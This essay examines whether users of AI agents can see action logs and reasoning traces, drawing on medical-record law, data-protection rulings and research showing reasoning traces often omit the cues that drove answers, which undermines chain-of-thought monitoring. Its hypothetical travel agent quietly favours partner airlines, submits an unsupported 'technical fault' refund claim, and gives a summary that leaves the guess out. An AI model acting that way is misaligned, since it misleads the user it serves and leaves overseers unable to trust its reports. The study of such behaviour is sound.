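The court gave two main reasons. The first was that information about a person remains, in a fundamental sense, their own, even after a doctor has written it down. This supports Joan's claim to only part of her agent's records. The second was that a patient who can't see the file may be unable to show whether the doctor acted loyally. This applies to Joan at least as well as to MacDonald, because the company secretly favors its partners.

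Australia's highest court, the High Court, rejected a similar claim four years later in *Breen v. Williams* (1996). Breen had a silicone breast implant that leaked. She wanted the handwritten notes of Williams, a plastic surgeon she had first consulted in 1978, partly to help her decide whether to join an American settlement with the manufacturer. Williams was willing to release the records if she gave up any claim over his treatment. He later offered a written report of her history, his findings, the diagnosis and the treatment, but Breen declined because she was claiming a right to the notes themselves. Williams said his notes often contained "conclusions, commentary and musing" that he might have written differently for a patient to read.

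That offer is close to what AI companies do when they show a reasoning summary instead of the trace, and the judges thought the offer was enough. Chief Justice Brennan held that a duty to inform a patient differs from a duty to give access to the records, and that the report would have met any duty to inform. Justices Dawson and Toohey saw no general duty of loyalty to enforce. They reasoned that a doctor treats a patient with professional skill but does not act as the patient's representative. They thought the Canadian judges had reached their result by "assertion rather than analysis".

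Dawson and Toohey's reasoning might still help Joan. They contrasted doctors with agents in the legal sense, who act on behalf of someone else (the principal). Documents that an agent creates while working for a principal generally belong to the principal. Software that books a flight and files a claim in Joan's name looks much more like an agent in this sense than a surgeon does. If the law treated it as one, the distinction that left Breen without her notes would favour giving Joan the booking, the claim form and probably the action log. The trace is a harder case, because the same judges quoted an English decision saying that even a solicitor may own the memoranda he makes for his own information while working for a client.

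*Breen* left private patients in Australia with no right to their records at common law. The Parliament of Australia's *Report on Access to Medical Records* treated the decision as a reason to legislate. According to AustLII's *Access to medical records*, amendments to the federal Privacy Act have since overridden it, so it no longer decides what most Australian patients can see. Australian patients therefore got access largely because the notes contain information about them, and HIPAA likewise gives people a right to health information about themselves. *McInerney* is unusual in relying so heavily on loyalty. This makes the medical precedent less useful to Joan, whose best argument is that the agent was working for her.

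### What a human agent would owe, and whether a company owes it

If Joan had hired a person to rebook her flight, the law of agency would already entitle her to accounts and information. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law from 2006, says that agents must keep and provide accounts of money and property they receive or pay out for the client. They must also make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that they know the client would want, subject to any agreement between the two.

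A human agent would therefore have to account for the €212 fare, and arguably tell Joan that a cheaper direct flight was available and that the cause on the refund form was a guess. The agent could report these facts in two sentences without handing over a diary. So the duty to account supports access to something like the action log and disclosure of some things that appear only in the trace, but it doesn't clearly require access to the trace itself.

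American courts disagree about how much of a lawyer's file a client may see. Some give clients only the end product, such as contracts and pleadings. New York's highest court went further in *Sage Realty v. Proskauer Rose* (1997). The client had changed law firms after a property financing and wanted the old firm's whole file. The firm handed over some of it but refused to release items such as internal memoranda and drafts. The court presumed that a client who has paid may see the entire file once the relationship ends, and it required the firm to justify any exceptions.

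One exception covers papers meant for internal use in the law office. The court's examples included a lawyer's assessment of the client and tentative first impressions of the issues, where the lawyer wrote them down mainly to direct the firm's own work. It reasoned that lawyers need to be able to set down their thoughts in private in order to represent people well. (Justice Rice, dissenting in the New Brunswick appeal court in MacDonald's case, had made a similar point about solicitors' notes.)

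Joan's trace closely fits those examples. It includes an assessment of the client ("she probably doesn't read her mail closely") and a tentative impression of the facts ("technical fault is common"). It is less clear whether the reason for the exception also applies to a model. The court would probably have left the flight search, the payment and the claim in the client's file.

All this assumes that someone owes Joan an agent's duties. The software can't owe them, because it isn't a legal person. A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Either Joan or the company could count as the user here, since Joan gave the program its task but the company runs it and wrote its standing directions. If anyone owes Joan these duties, it is more plausibly the company.

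In Australia, whether someone is a fiduciary depends on what they have undertaken to do for another person, according to a 2012 judgment quoted in a judge's speech, the Federal Court of Australia's *Breach of fiduciary duty*. The undertaking must reasonably entitle the other person to expect them to act only in that person's interest. The speech adds that a financial adviser may be a "salesman" in one context and a fiduciary in another. In a separate speech, Owens (2026) quotes a more recent judgment with a stricter-sounding test of whether the person has "undertaken loyalty".

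Under this test, a travel company could avoid a fiduciary duty by being candid. If its terms say that it favours partner airlines, Joan can't reasonably expect undivided loyalty, and the company may owe her no fiduciary duty over the choice of flight. If it advertises an agent that works for her and hides the preference, she has a much better claim. A duty that depends on an undertaking can easily lead to the odd result that companies with the most divided interests have to disclose the least. Doctors have less room to contract out of the duty, at least in Canada, because the Supreme Court attached it to the doctor-patient relationship itself.

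Nobody seems to have settled how these rules apply to AI agents. The cases suggest that if a company has taken on an agent's role, a user who relies on its service has a good claim to the action log but a weak one to the reasoning trace.

### Records about a person, and decisions about a person

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024 grant detailed rights that rest on the other two grounds.

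| Provision | Who can use it | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15, general right | Anyone whose personal data an organisation processes | A copy of the data, and details such as its purposes and recipients |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Anyone subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| AI Act Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Mainly regulators and the businesses that supply or use high-risk systems | Automatic logs, which those businesses must keep for at least six months |
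| AI Act Article 86 | People adversely affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

None of these provisions mentions reasoning traces, but the general right in Article 15 comes closest to covering them because it applies to personal data in any form. Patients can already use it to get their medical records. In case C-307/22, a German patient who suspected a dentist of making mistakes asked for a copy of the dental records, and the dentist wanted the patient to pay for it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the first copy is free and that the patient need not give a reason. The copy must include whole documents if the patient needs them to check that the data are accurate and complete.

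How much of a trace counts as personal data depends on two older cases that are hard to reconcile. In *Nowak* (2017), the court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script are the candidate's personal data, even though they are also the examiner's opinions. By that reasoning, the remark about Joan's mail habits would be her personal data. In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted the internal document in which an official had analysed their cases. The court held that facts about the applicants were personal data but the legal analysis was not. Under *YS*, the agent's thoughts about connections and departure times are probably not Joan's data, although they explain her booking.

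Joan might therefore get one unflattering sentence without the explanation around it, unless she could show that she needed the rest to understand it. She would get nothing if the company had already deleted the trace, because Article 15 applies only to data an organisation still holds.

Joan has a stronger case for seeing the action log. In *Pankki S* (2023), a customer of a Finnish bank who also worked there asked who had looked at his account data. The court held that he could learn when and why staff had consulted it, but usually not the employees' names. Reading Joan's email, charging her card and submitting her claim are all operations on her data. Whether the €198 fare counts as her data is less certain, because it is a fact about a flight. She could say that the search was for her and affected what she paid, and *Nowak* defines personal data broadly enough to make that a serious argument.

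In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment that could weaken this route by letting organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might call Joan's request abuse because she mostly wants to know whether she got a fair deal, although the dental patient also had a purpose beyond data protection and still won.

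A clearer ruling supports the ground based on decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found the customer's credit inadequate. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, how it had reached that result. The Court of Justice ruled on February 27, 2025 that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. If the company claimed that this would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

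The court also said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would count as a concise and intelligible explanation. It suggested that the company might instead tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. The ruling is therefore awkward to cite in favour of unfiltered access, because handing over a long and confusing trace might not satisfy the duty. It is closer to an argument for good reasoning summaries, provided they describe what was actually applied.

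The right may not help Joan against the travel company, because it covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and the company could say that the agent merely carried out her request. She has a better case against the airline if its software rejects her refund claim. The €176 at stake isn't obviously too small to count as significant, since the Austrian contract cost €10 a month.

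The comparison with patients is weakest here, because a patient is both the person served and the person the clinician makes decisions about, while an AI agent often serves one person and makes decisions about another. If a landlord uses an AI agent to screen applications for a flat, the landlord is the user, but it is a rejected applicant who has a right to an explanation. Laws that base rights on decisions will tend to protect the people agents make decisions about rather than the people who use them.

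The AI Act's rules on logs and explanations concern high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The Act doesn't list booking flights as a high-risk use. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it doesn't require them to store a model's reasoning. A business that uses such a system must retain any logs under its control. A private person who uses one for personal purposes has no such duty under the Act, and no general right to see the supplier's logs.

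The start date for these provisions is also unsettled. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and both the Council and the Parliament supported December 2, 2027 for the systems to which Article 86 applies. Article 86 is outside the chapter they proposed to postpone, but it depends on that chapter's definition of high risk, so it is unclear when it will take effect in practice.

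### The recording behind the note

A person with a clear right to a record may not have a right to the material behind it. A recent American case concerned this boundary for material that came from an AI system.

AI scribes record a medical visit and draft the note for the clinician to edit. More than a quarter of US practices use them, according to STAT News' *After hospitals, patients get a turn to bring AI* (2026). The patient can normally read the finished note, but the recording usually stays with the health system, which often deletes it quickly.

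In March 2026 Gail Renee Raphael had a video appointment with her primary care doctor at The Vancouver Clinic in Washington state. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* reports that it was their last. The fullest account of what followed is Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, published by the American Medical Association (AMA), which had filed a brief supporting the clinic. During the call, Raphael and the doctor discussed the doctor's failed attempts to find Raphael a rheumatologist. At the end, the doctor said she was withdrawing from Raphael's care. A system called DAX had recorded the conversation and drafted a summary for the doctor to correct and complete.

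Raphael sued for the recording in Clark County Superior Court, in *Raphael v. Mantei*, and sought a preliminary injunction. Washington law gave her a strong starting point. *RCW 70.02.080* lets patients examine and copy their recorded health care information, and gives providers at most fifteen working days to respond. *RCW 70.02.010* (2023) defines this as information, "whether oral or recorded in any form or medium", that identifies the patient and directly relates to their care. It's hard to see how a recording of a medical appointment could fall outside that definition.

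The dispute was over an exception in the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 70.02.090*, which allows a provider to refuse access to information that it compiled and uses "solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review, or administrative purposes". Raphael argued that the recording did not fit this description, while the clinic said the recording served only an administrative purpose.

The AMA and the state's medical and hospital associations argued in support of the clinic. They compared the recording to dictation and handwritten notes, which help a doctor produce the chart without being part of it. They said that only the final note reflects the doctor's professional judgment and that only it is used to provide care. They argued that a ruling for Raphael would have expanded the law to cover a new kind of temporary, machine-made material. Henry reports that they also wanted such aids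 protected from discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents.

The court agreed with the clinic on August 7, 2026. It took "administrative purpose" to mean "for the internal operation or use of an institution" and found that helping doctors with the time-consuming job of writing up a visit qualified. The recording was therefore exempt.

That reading is reasonable, but others are possible. The statute says "solely", and the passages Henry quotes establish an administrative purpose without explaining why it was the only one. A doctor writes a note partly so that clinicians can treat the patient later, so a recording used to write it arguably serves treatment too. The court also adopted a broad definition. Clinics use nearly all their records internally, so a later court would have to keep the exception from eliminating the right of access.

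The comparison with handwritten notes also shows how far the boundary of the record can move. In *Breen*, the surgeon's handwritten notes were the medical record, and the case was about whether the patient could see them. Thirty years later, medical associations cite handwritten notes as something that obviously isn't part of the record. Once a more polished document exists, the earlier one starts to seem disposable.

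The trial court's ruling binds no other court, and it interprets a single state's statute based on how one clinic used its recordings. A clinic that kept them to train software, or whose doctors replayed them before choosing a treatment, would find it harder to satisfy the word "solely". Law360 suggested that the dispute could signal more litigation to come.

Federal law doesn't settle whether an AI scribe's recording or transcript belongs to HIPAA's designated record set, the records patients have a right to access. The law firm McDermott advises that it may, depending on the context, the timing and how the clinician works. Patients have no right to drafts, but McDermott warns that if a busy doctor puts off finishing the note, the recording or transcript may become part of the set by default.

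Where it is unclear whether patients are entitled to recordings of their visits, health systems have mostly decided in their own favour. UCSF Health tells patients that they can't have a copy because the recording is a temporary aid outside the designated record set, and that it deletes recordings within 30 days. It also generally forbids patients to record visits on their own devices. New state rules don't seem to give patients access to the audio either, and instead concern telling them about AI or checking what it produces. PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* (2026) lists a spoken disclosure before recording in Louisiana, notice to patients and a review of the note in Rhode Island, and in California a disclaimer on AI messages that no clinician has read.

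The best argument for giving patients the recording is that it lets them check the note. Michael Trueman, a former NHS doctor who built an app that records visits for patients, told STAT News that access to the raw data is a "safety feature" because patients can check it when a summary looks wrong. Karandeep Singh, the chief AI officer at UCSD Health, argued that patients should have the same rights as clinicians over a two-way conversation. Srinath Adusumalli of the University of Pennsylvania Health System worried about confusion if patients' tools and clinicians' tools interpreted the same visit differently. That is a fair worry about a second AI summary, but it applies much less to the audio, which records what people said.

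### Where the trace and the log belong

A reasoning trace resembles the recording in some ways. Software produces it as a step towards another output, the company may delete it soon afterwards, and the user normally sees only a summary. A company could use the reasoning in *Raphael* to argue that the trace is for internal use.

But the associations excluded the recording mainly because it contains no professional judgment. An agent's judgment, if it appears anywhere, appears in the trace. Joan's trace contains the choice of flight and the decision to guess at a cause, so by that standard it is closer to the assessment in a clinical note than to the audio of a visit. The case for disclosing it would be fairly strong under *McInerney*, which covered whatever the doctor considered in treating the patient. It would be weak under *Sage Realty*, because the trace contains the kind of first impressions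 that the New York court let lawyers withhold.

The clinic also differs in that someone took responsibility for a final account. Raphael's doctor edited the draft and put a final note in the chart. Joan's agent made the booking straight from its trace. The reasoning summary came afterwards and left out the guess, and no person reviewed it. If a recording can become the record by default when a doctor fails to finish the note, there is a similar case for treating a trace as the record when nobody writes a proper account at all. A company could meet that argument without disclosing the trace by writing an account of the reasons and guesses and taking responsibility for it. Whether it could write that account truthfully is a separate problem.

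The action log records what has already happened to Joan's inbox, her card and her refund claim. It isn't preparation for a later document, so it isn't working material in this sense. It resembles the accounts a human agent must keep, and a court that followed *Sage Realty* would have little reason to treat it as someone's private thoughts. Some entries, such as search results or an internal call to a partner airline's system, could still cause disputes.

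Joan can also reconstruct part of the log without the company's help, from her card statement, the booking confirmation and the claim the airline received. That makes it harder for the company to call those entries internal. Those documents don't help her with the search results, where she would find the cheaper flight.

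## Whether the record is a true account of how the decision was made

The third premise is that an AI record is a true account of the work, as a clinical note is. The part about clinical notes is shakier than it sounds, because notes often list examinations that nobody in the room saw. The part about AI depends on which record one means and on what it is supposed to be an account of. A record of a decision can be any of four things:

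- A log of events gives what happened and when, like the entry for Joan's €212 booking.
- A cause of the decision is text that helped to produce it, so that different text might have led to a different booking.
- A report of the reasoning describes how the decision came about, rightly or wrongly.
- A justification gives reasons that support the decision, whether or not they played any part in it.

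The findings in a clinical note are a log of events, though the clinician usually writes them from memory. The assessment is either a report of how the clinician reached the decision or a justification for it, and a reader usually can't tell which. The note also becomes a cause of later decisions when the next clinician relies on it.

The action log records events and little else. The reasoning trace is harder to classify. The model generates it before acting, so it can be a cause of the action, and it reads like a report. It can also be a justification, if the model's internal calculations had settled the answer before the trace reached it. The reasoning summary is a report on the trace rather than on the decision.

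### How accurate clinical notes are

Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, explain why notes contain more than a record of the visit. In 1995 the US agency that runs Medicare began tying payment to what doctors documented. Electronic records then made it easy to fill a note with ready-made text. A note is also the doctor's main defence if a patient sues.

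The researchers observed and audio-recorded nine trainee emergency doctors during 180 visits. They told the doctors that the study was about how they interviewed and examined patients, so that nobody would write more careful notes than usual. According to the notes, the doctors asked about a median of 14 body systems, but the recordings confirmed only five. The recordings confirmed 38.5 percent of the documented questions about body systems, and observers confirmed 53.2 percent of the documented examinations they could check.

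Part of the first gap comes from a stock phrase, "all other systems negative", which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. Excluding that phrase raises the figure to 54.2 percent. The unsupported entries were mostly about less important parts of the examination. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, 3 of 55 documented examinations of those areas lacked support, compared with 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ear, nose and throat. The doctors were all trainees from a single programme, so the percentages may not apply to other doctors.

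Notes can also leave things out. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compares notes by 11 clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs with recordings of 49 visits. Most of the notes omitted some part of the visit. They accurately reflected the issues patients raised in 31 cases and the issues clinicians raised in only 21.

Both studies compare notes with what people said and did. Neither could show whether an assessment gives the reasons that actually led the clinician to a diagnosis, because a recording doesn't capture those reasons. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about AI, cites psychological work from 1977 on how people explain their own thinking. According to the paper, such explanations serve to teach or convince a listener and may reveal little about the thinking itself. If that is true of clinicians,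 a note's assessment may be no more faithful than an AI's reasoning trace.

### What a signed note still has

The trainee and the supervising doctor both signed the emergency notes, and many of the entries still lacked support. A signature doesn't guarantee accuracy, but it does identify someone who has to answer for the note. A patient who reads about an examination that never took place knows whom to ask, and the doctor risks a complaint, a lawsuit or a colleague's distrust.

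Colleagues also act on what the author writes. *PhenoPad*, a study of a note-taking system that records visits, quotes a physician who liked the recordings because other doctors would no longer "have to take my words for it". Without recordings, colleagues have to rely on the note, which gives its author a reason to be careful about anything that could affect treatment. That might be why the trainees' notes were most reliable about the part of the body that hurt.

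Joan can't question her agent in the same way. A doctor keeps some memory of a visit, though it fades. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) point out in *State over Tokens* that a language model carries nothing from one step to the next except the text so far. If Joan asks next week why the claim cited a technical fault, the model will generate a new answer from whatever text the software gives it. If that text doesn't include the trace, the model has no record of the guess, and its answer can only be a reconstruction.

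The company could take responsibility for the agent, as a hospital does for its staff. Joan could then complain to the company, which could pay her back. But the company would have to find out why the agent chose the flight, and the trace may not show the reason.

### How researchers test a trace

Researchers can't simply look up a model's real reasons, so they plant one and see whether it appears in the trace. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the usual procedure:

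1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and note its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer. One hint is that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint very probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose traces acknowledge the hint. If a hint changes 200 answers and 50 of the traces acknowledge it, the rate is 25 percent.

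*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that when models used a hint to reach an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so a long trace is not necessarily a faithful one.

Those models date from early 2025, and later results are higher but vary widely. Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not consistently have higher rates.

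The type of hint also mattered. Hints that supposedly came from a stolen answer key were acknowledged in the trace 79.4 percent of the time, compared with 53.9 percent for hints from the professor and 35.5 percent for hints that the model itself had given that answer before. Quiet social pressure seems less likely to show up in the trace than an obvious breach of the rules. A standing instruction to prefer partner airlines is probably more like social pressure, though Young didn't test anything of that kind.

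All these percentages are rough. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, almost double the earlier figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that the grading was more generous. Grading the same responses with a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 68.3 to 98.9 percent.

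Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. A model performs a huge number of calculations in parallel, and any account in words has to leave most of them out, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Allowing models to write more raised the share of traces that mentioned the hint, to as much as 90 percent in some settings.

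This is a good reason not to call such traces deceptive. It doesn't help Joan much, though, because she can't learn the deciding factor from a trace that leaves it out, even if the omission is only compression.

### Cues that an agent finds for itself

In the standard test, the hint is part of the question, but an agent gets much of its information from tools, as Joan's did when it searched her email. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether it matters where the hint appears.

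They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt included a cue to the user's own leanings. Some cues were in the user's message, and others were in the result of a tool call. Some stated the preference outright, while others left the model to infer it from raw emails, notes or browsing history. The researchers then measured how often the answer followed the user's preference without any statement in the trace that the model was tailoring it:

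silent following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose traces record the tailoring)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 40 percent of their traces record it, then 30 percent of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the preference without a record of it in the trace.

All 15 models silently followed cues more often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in a message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. They also tended to leave less of a record of cues they had to infer than of explicit ones. Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four.

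The models were answering questions of opinion and judgment, and the researchers scripted the tool calls in advance, so the numbers may not apply to bookings. The pattern is still worrying for someone in Joan's position. If her inbox were full of receipts from expensive hotels, an agent might choose a pricier flight because of them and never mention them in its trace.

### When the task needs written reasoning

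The best argument for trusting traces is that most hint tests are too easy. A model can use a hint like "the answer is B" without writing anything down, so the hint need not appear in the trace. The model does have to write out its steps when a problem is too hard to solve without them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It took maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts and added a clue to the answer. Some clues had to be worked out, such as an email saying the answer was the solution to a brainteaser plus four. If a model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue. METR collected 21,272 runs with clues too complex for the models to use without written reasoning. The trace plausibly left out both the clue and the steps for working it out in only three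 of them.

That is an impressive result, but it relies on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. A trace passes if it either mentions the clue or shows every major step of the reasoning. In METR's own example, a trace would pass if it said the numbers came from a dream and then did the right arithmetic with them. Under a stricter definition, which requires the trace to mention using the clue, models weren't reliably faithful even when the clue was complex. The relaxed definition suits a safety team looking for suspicious calculations, but Joan also needs to know where the agent got its information, because the problem with her refund claim is that "technical fault" had no source.

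Dhoot (2026), in *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, found a similar pattern in 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When given simple hints, every model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that answer when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5. With hints that required calculation, the difference was never more than 5 points.

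However, models differ in which tasks they need written steps for. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing anything down, but most of the others could not. Models usually worked out hints in writing even when they could do it silently, but Dhoot warns that they could stop if developers trained them against monitoring.

A model's written reasoning can omit some of the work behind its answer, even when it is long. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), researchers let models produce meaningless filler before answering. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8 to 57.0 percent on one task and from 71.8 to 81.8 percent on another. The filler had no content, so the model must have done the extra work internally. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes the reverse, in which a model writes many of its steps after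 it has in effect settled on its answer. It also suggests that traces may be least informative about how an answer formed on the tasks where writing helps most, though the evidence comes mainly from one kind of planning puzzle.

These findings are compatible with METR's, because a trace can contain all the necessary steps even if their order misleads readers about when the model reached its answer. But METR's result covers hard problems, and Joan's agent had an easy one. Choosing among nine flights takes little written reasoning, and applying a one-line preference for partner airlines takes even less, so her case is the kind where a trace is least dependable.

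Developers' assurances can instead be about whether a model's stated reasoning matches what it does next. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8's "verbalized reasoning is a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". Joan's trace would easily meet that standard, since the agent wrote that it would book the one-stop flight and then booked it, but that doesn't show why it preferred that flight.

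### Whether the words mean what they seem to mean

The tests so far have assumed that the words in a trace have the same function for the model as for a reader. Kambhampati and colleagues think this assumption is unjustified. Developers typically train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which doesn't guarantee that the intermediate text is correct. When DeepSeek-R1 generated the word "aha" partway through a problem, its developers treated it as a sign of sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the model has no lasting internal state for an insight to change, and that the only difference at the next step is one more word in the text.

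Several of the same researchers tested this in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) by training small models from scratch to find the shortest path through a maze. The training examples included the steps of a standard search algorithm, so a program could check whether each step in a model's trace was valid. The models often found the right path after invalid steps. The researchers then trained other models on mazes paired with the steps for a different maze. Those models did about as well, and better on unfamiliar types of maze.

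This shows that a trace can improve answers without making sense as an argument, but not that the traces of large commercial models are meaningless. Those models learned from human writing, where words have their usual meanings, and METR's results would be very hard to explain if the models didn't use the arithmetic in their traces to reach their answers.

Levy and colleagues take a more moderate position, and their analogy is useful. Imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory is wiped every ten seconds, and you can add only one word each time. You would write down what you needed next, perhaps in private shorthand, and leave out most of the calculations. A model works in much the same way. At each step it reads all the text so far, *S*, and adds one more piece, *M*(*S*):

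*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ)

Levy and colleagues give the example of a series of numbers, 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which a formula produces each number from the earlier ones. A program needs the first five to calculate 42, but they don't show the formula. The program could even add ten to each number before storing it and subtract the ten before using it. The stored numbers would then be false if read at face value, but the answer would still be right.

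A trace can therefore be a real cause of a decision and a poor report of it. The decision may also have more than one cause. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes earlier work by Dutta and colleagues, who found models solving a problem by a shortcut while also following the written steps, with the two routes merging late in the calculation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) observe in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that people often take a trace for an account of where the answer came from.

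### Notes that software drafts and a clinician signs

When an AI scribe drafts a note and a doctor signs it, it isn't obvious whose reasoning the note records. The software works from the conversation, so the draft can include the doctor's reasoning if the doctor explains the diagnosis aloud. Otherwise, the assessment has to come from the doctor's later edits or from the software's prediction of what a doctor would think. A busy doctor may read a plausible prediction, agree with it and sign. The note then contains a justification that the doctor accepts but that may have had nothing to do with the decision.

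The available studies provide little evidence of how often this happens. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a 2025 review, covers six papers, only one of which was designed to measure accuracy. The notes in that study scored 48 out of 50 on average, with a few invented details in a sample of 35. In another, on dermatologists, the share of the note that the user contributed fell by nearly half. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* scores notes on seven qualities, including accuracy, completeness and conciseness, but not on whether the assessment gives the clinician's own reasons.

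A note isn't necessarily less accurate because someone else drafted it. Human scribes helped with about half of the visits that Berdahl and colleagues observed. The notes were about as accurate with a scribe as without one, though the study was too small to be conclusive.

The doctor's signature is more reliable if the doctor can check the draft against a recording. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, warn that if a health system destroys the recording before anyone has properly validated the transcript, doctors have to rely on memory to find errors. They want doctors to review each note before it enters the record, and to tell patients that they do. A patient can at least hold the doctor responsible for a signed AI draft, while Joan's reasoning summary has no signature.

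### How far to trust an action log

Kambhampati and colleagues criticize traces but exclude tool calls and their results, because those have a meaning outside the model. Joan can check the booking entry against her confirmation email without a theory of how models reason.

The log's quality still depends on the software that keeps it. *TraceCompiler* (2026) uses records from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing agents. AppWorld's logs mask the access tokens, the temporary credentials that an agent gets when it logs in and presents with later requests. A reader of the log therefore can't match a later action to the login it depended on. *TraceCompiler* recovered the missing values by replaying each run, which worked because the simulator gives the same results every time. Replaying a booking with a real airline could give different results, because fares and seats will have changed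 by the next day. Masking credentials is sensible, but a company could leave other information out of its logs for less innocent reasons.

An accurate log can also contain false statements. Joan's log correctly records that the agent told the airline "technical fault", but that doesn't make the statement true. Zhang's tamper-evident design would expose changes to past entries, but it couldn't reveal an event that was never logged.

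With those limits, the third premise holds for action logs. They may even be more accurate than the findings in a clinical note, because software writes each entry as the tool runs and doesn't have to satisfy billing rules or fill in a template. The main condition is that someone outside the company can check which events the log covers.

### How far to trust a trace or a summary

If the third premise means that traces reliably show why an agent acted, it fails. Traces are still useful evidence, especially for what they contain. The line where Joan's agent guesses the cause of the cancellation is believable because the airline's email gave no cause and the claim form contains the same guess. The absence of any mention of partner airlines is much weaker evidence, because hints often change answers without appearing in the trace.

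Summaries are even less reliable as accounts of the decision. Young searched for keywords and found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of traces but only 28.6 percent of the final answers written for the user. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A final answer isn't a summary of the trace, so this is only suggestive, but it shows how much of the working text can be left out of the text meant for a reader.

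Applying the hint test to Joan's case would be a better way to find out whether the direction about partner airlines caused her booking. The company could run her request 50 times with the direction and 50 times without it, using the nine search results saved in the log. If the agent chose the partner airline 40 times with the direction and five times without it, the direction would be the likely reason, whatever the trace contained. This wouldn't prove what happened in her original run, but it would give her the kind of what-if answer the EU's Court of Justice suggested in the Austrian credit case. Joan couldn't run the test herself, even with the full trace, because the company controls both the model and the directions.

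## Whether readers can use the record to catch mistakes

The fourth premise is that users can make good use of the AI record. For Joan, that mostly means noticing when her agent has made a mistake. Even an accurate record does not help with this if readers find it convincing whether or not the work was sound.

In the 2017 survey, about a fifth of patients who read their notes reported catching mistakes. Patients have an advantage in doing this that AI users only sometimes share.

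### Why more trust is not the goal

To measure calibrated trust, researchers need to know how often people accept a system's work when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. The more the first rate exceeds the second, the better people are at telling good work from bad.

Suppose an agent gets 80 of every 100 bookings right, and its users approve 70 percent of both the good bookings and the bad ones. That is 56 good bookings and 14 bad ones. The company then adds a friendly explanation, and both approval rates rise to 90 percent. Users now approve 72 good bookings and 18 bad ones. They trust the agent more, but they are no better at spotting a bad booking, and four more bad ones get through.

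A study that asks only whether people trust a system more can't distinguish this from a real improvement.

### What patients already know

The patient who wrote "It's the left foot, not the right" didn't need medical training to correct the note. Patients know their own history and symptoms, and they were there when the clinician examined and talked to them. They can check the note against this knowledge because it doesn't come from the note. They are less able to judge the parts that require expertise, which may be why people who worked in health care found more mistakes than other readers.

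Joan has some knowledge of this kind. She knows what she asked for, can check her inbox, and will find out whether the flight gets her to Vienna by noon. But she didn't watch the agent work, since people use agents so they don't have to, and she doesn't know which flights were on sale.

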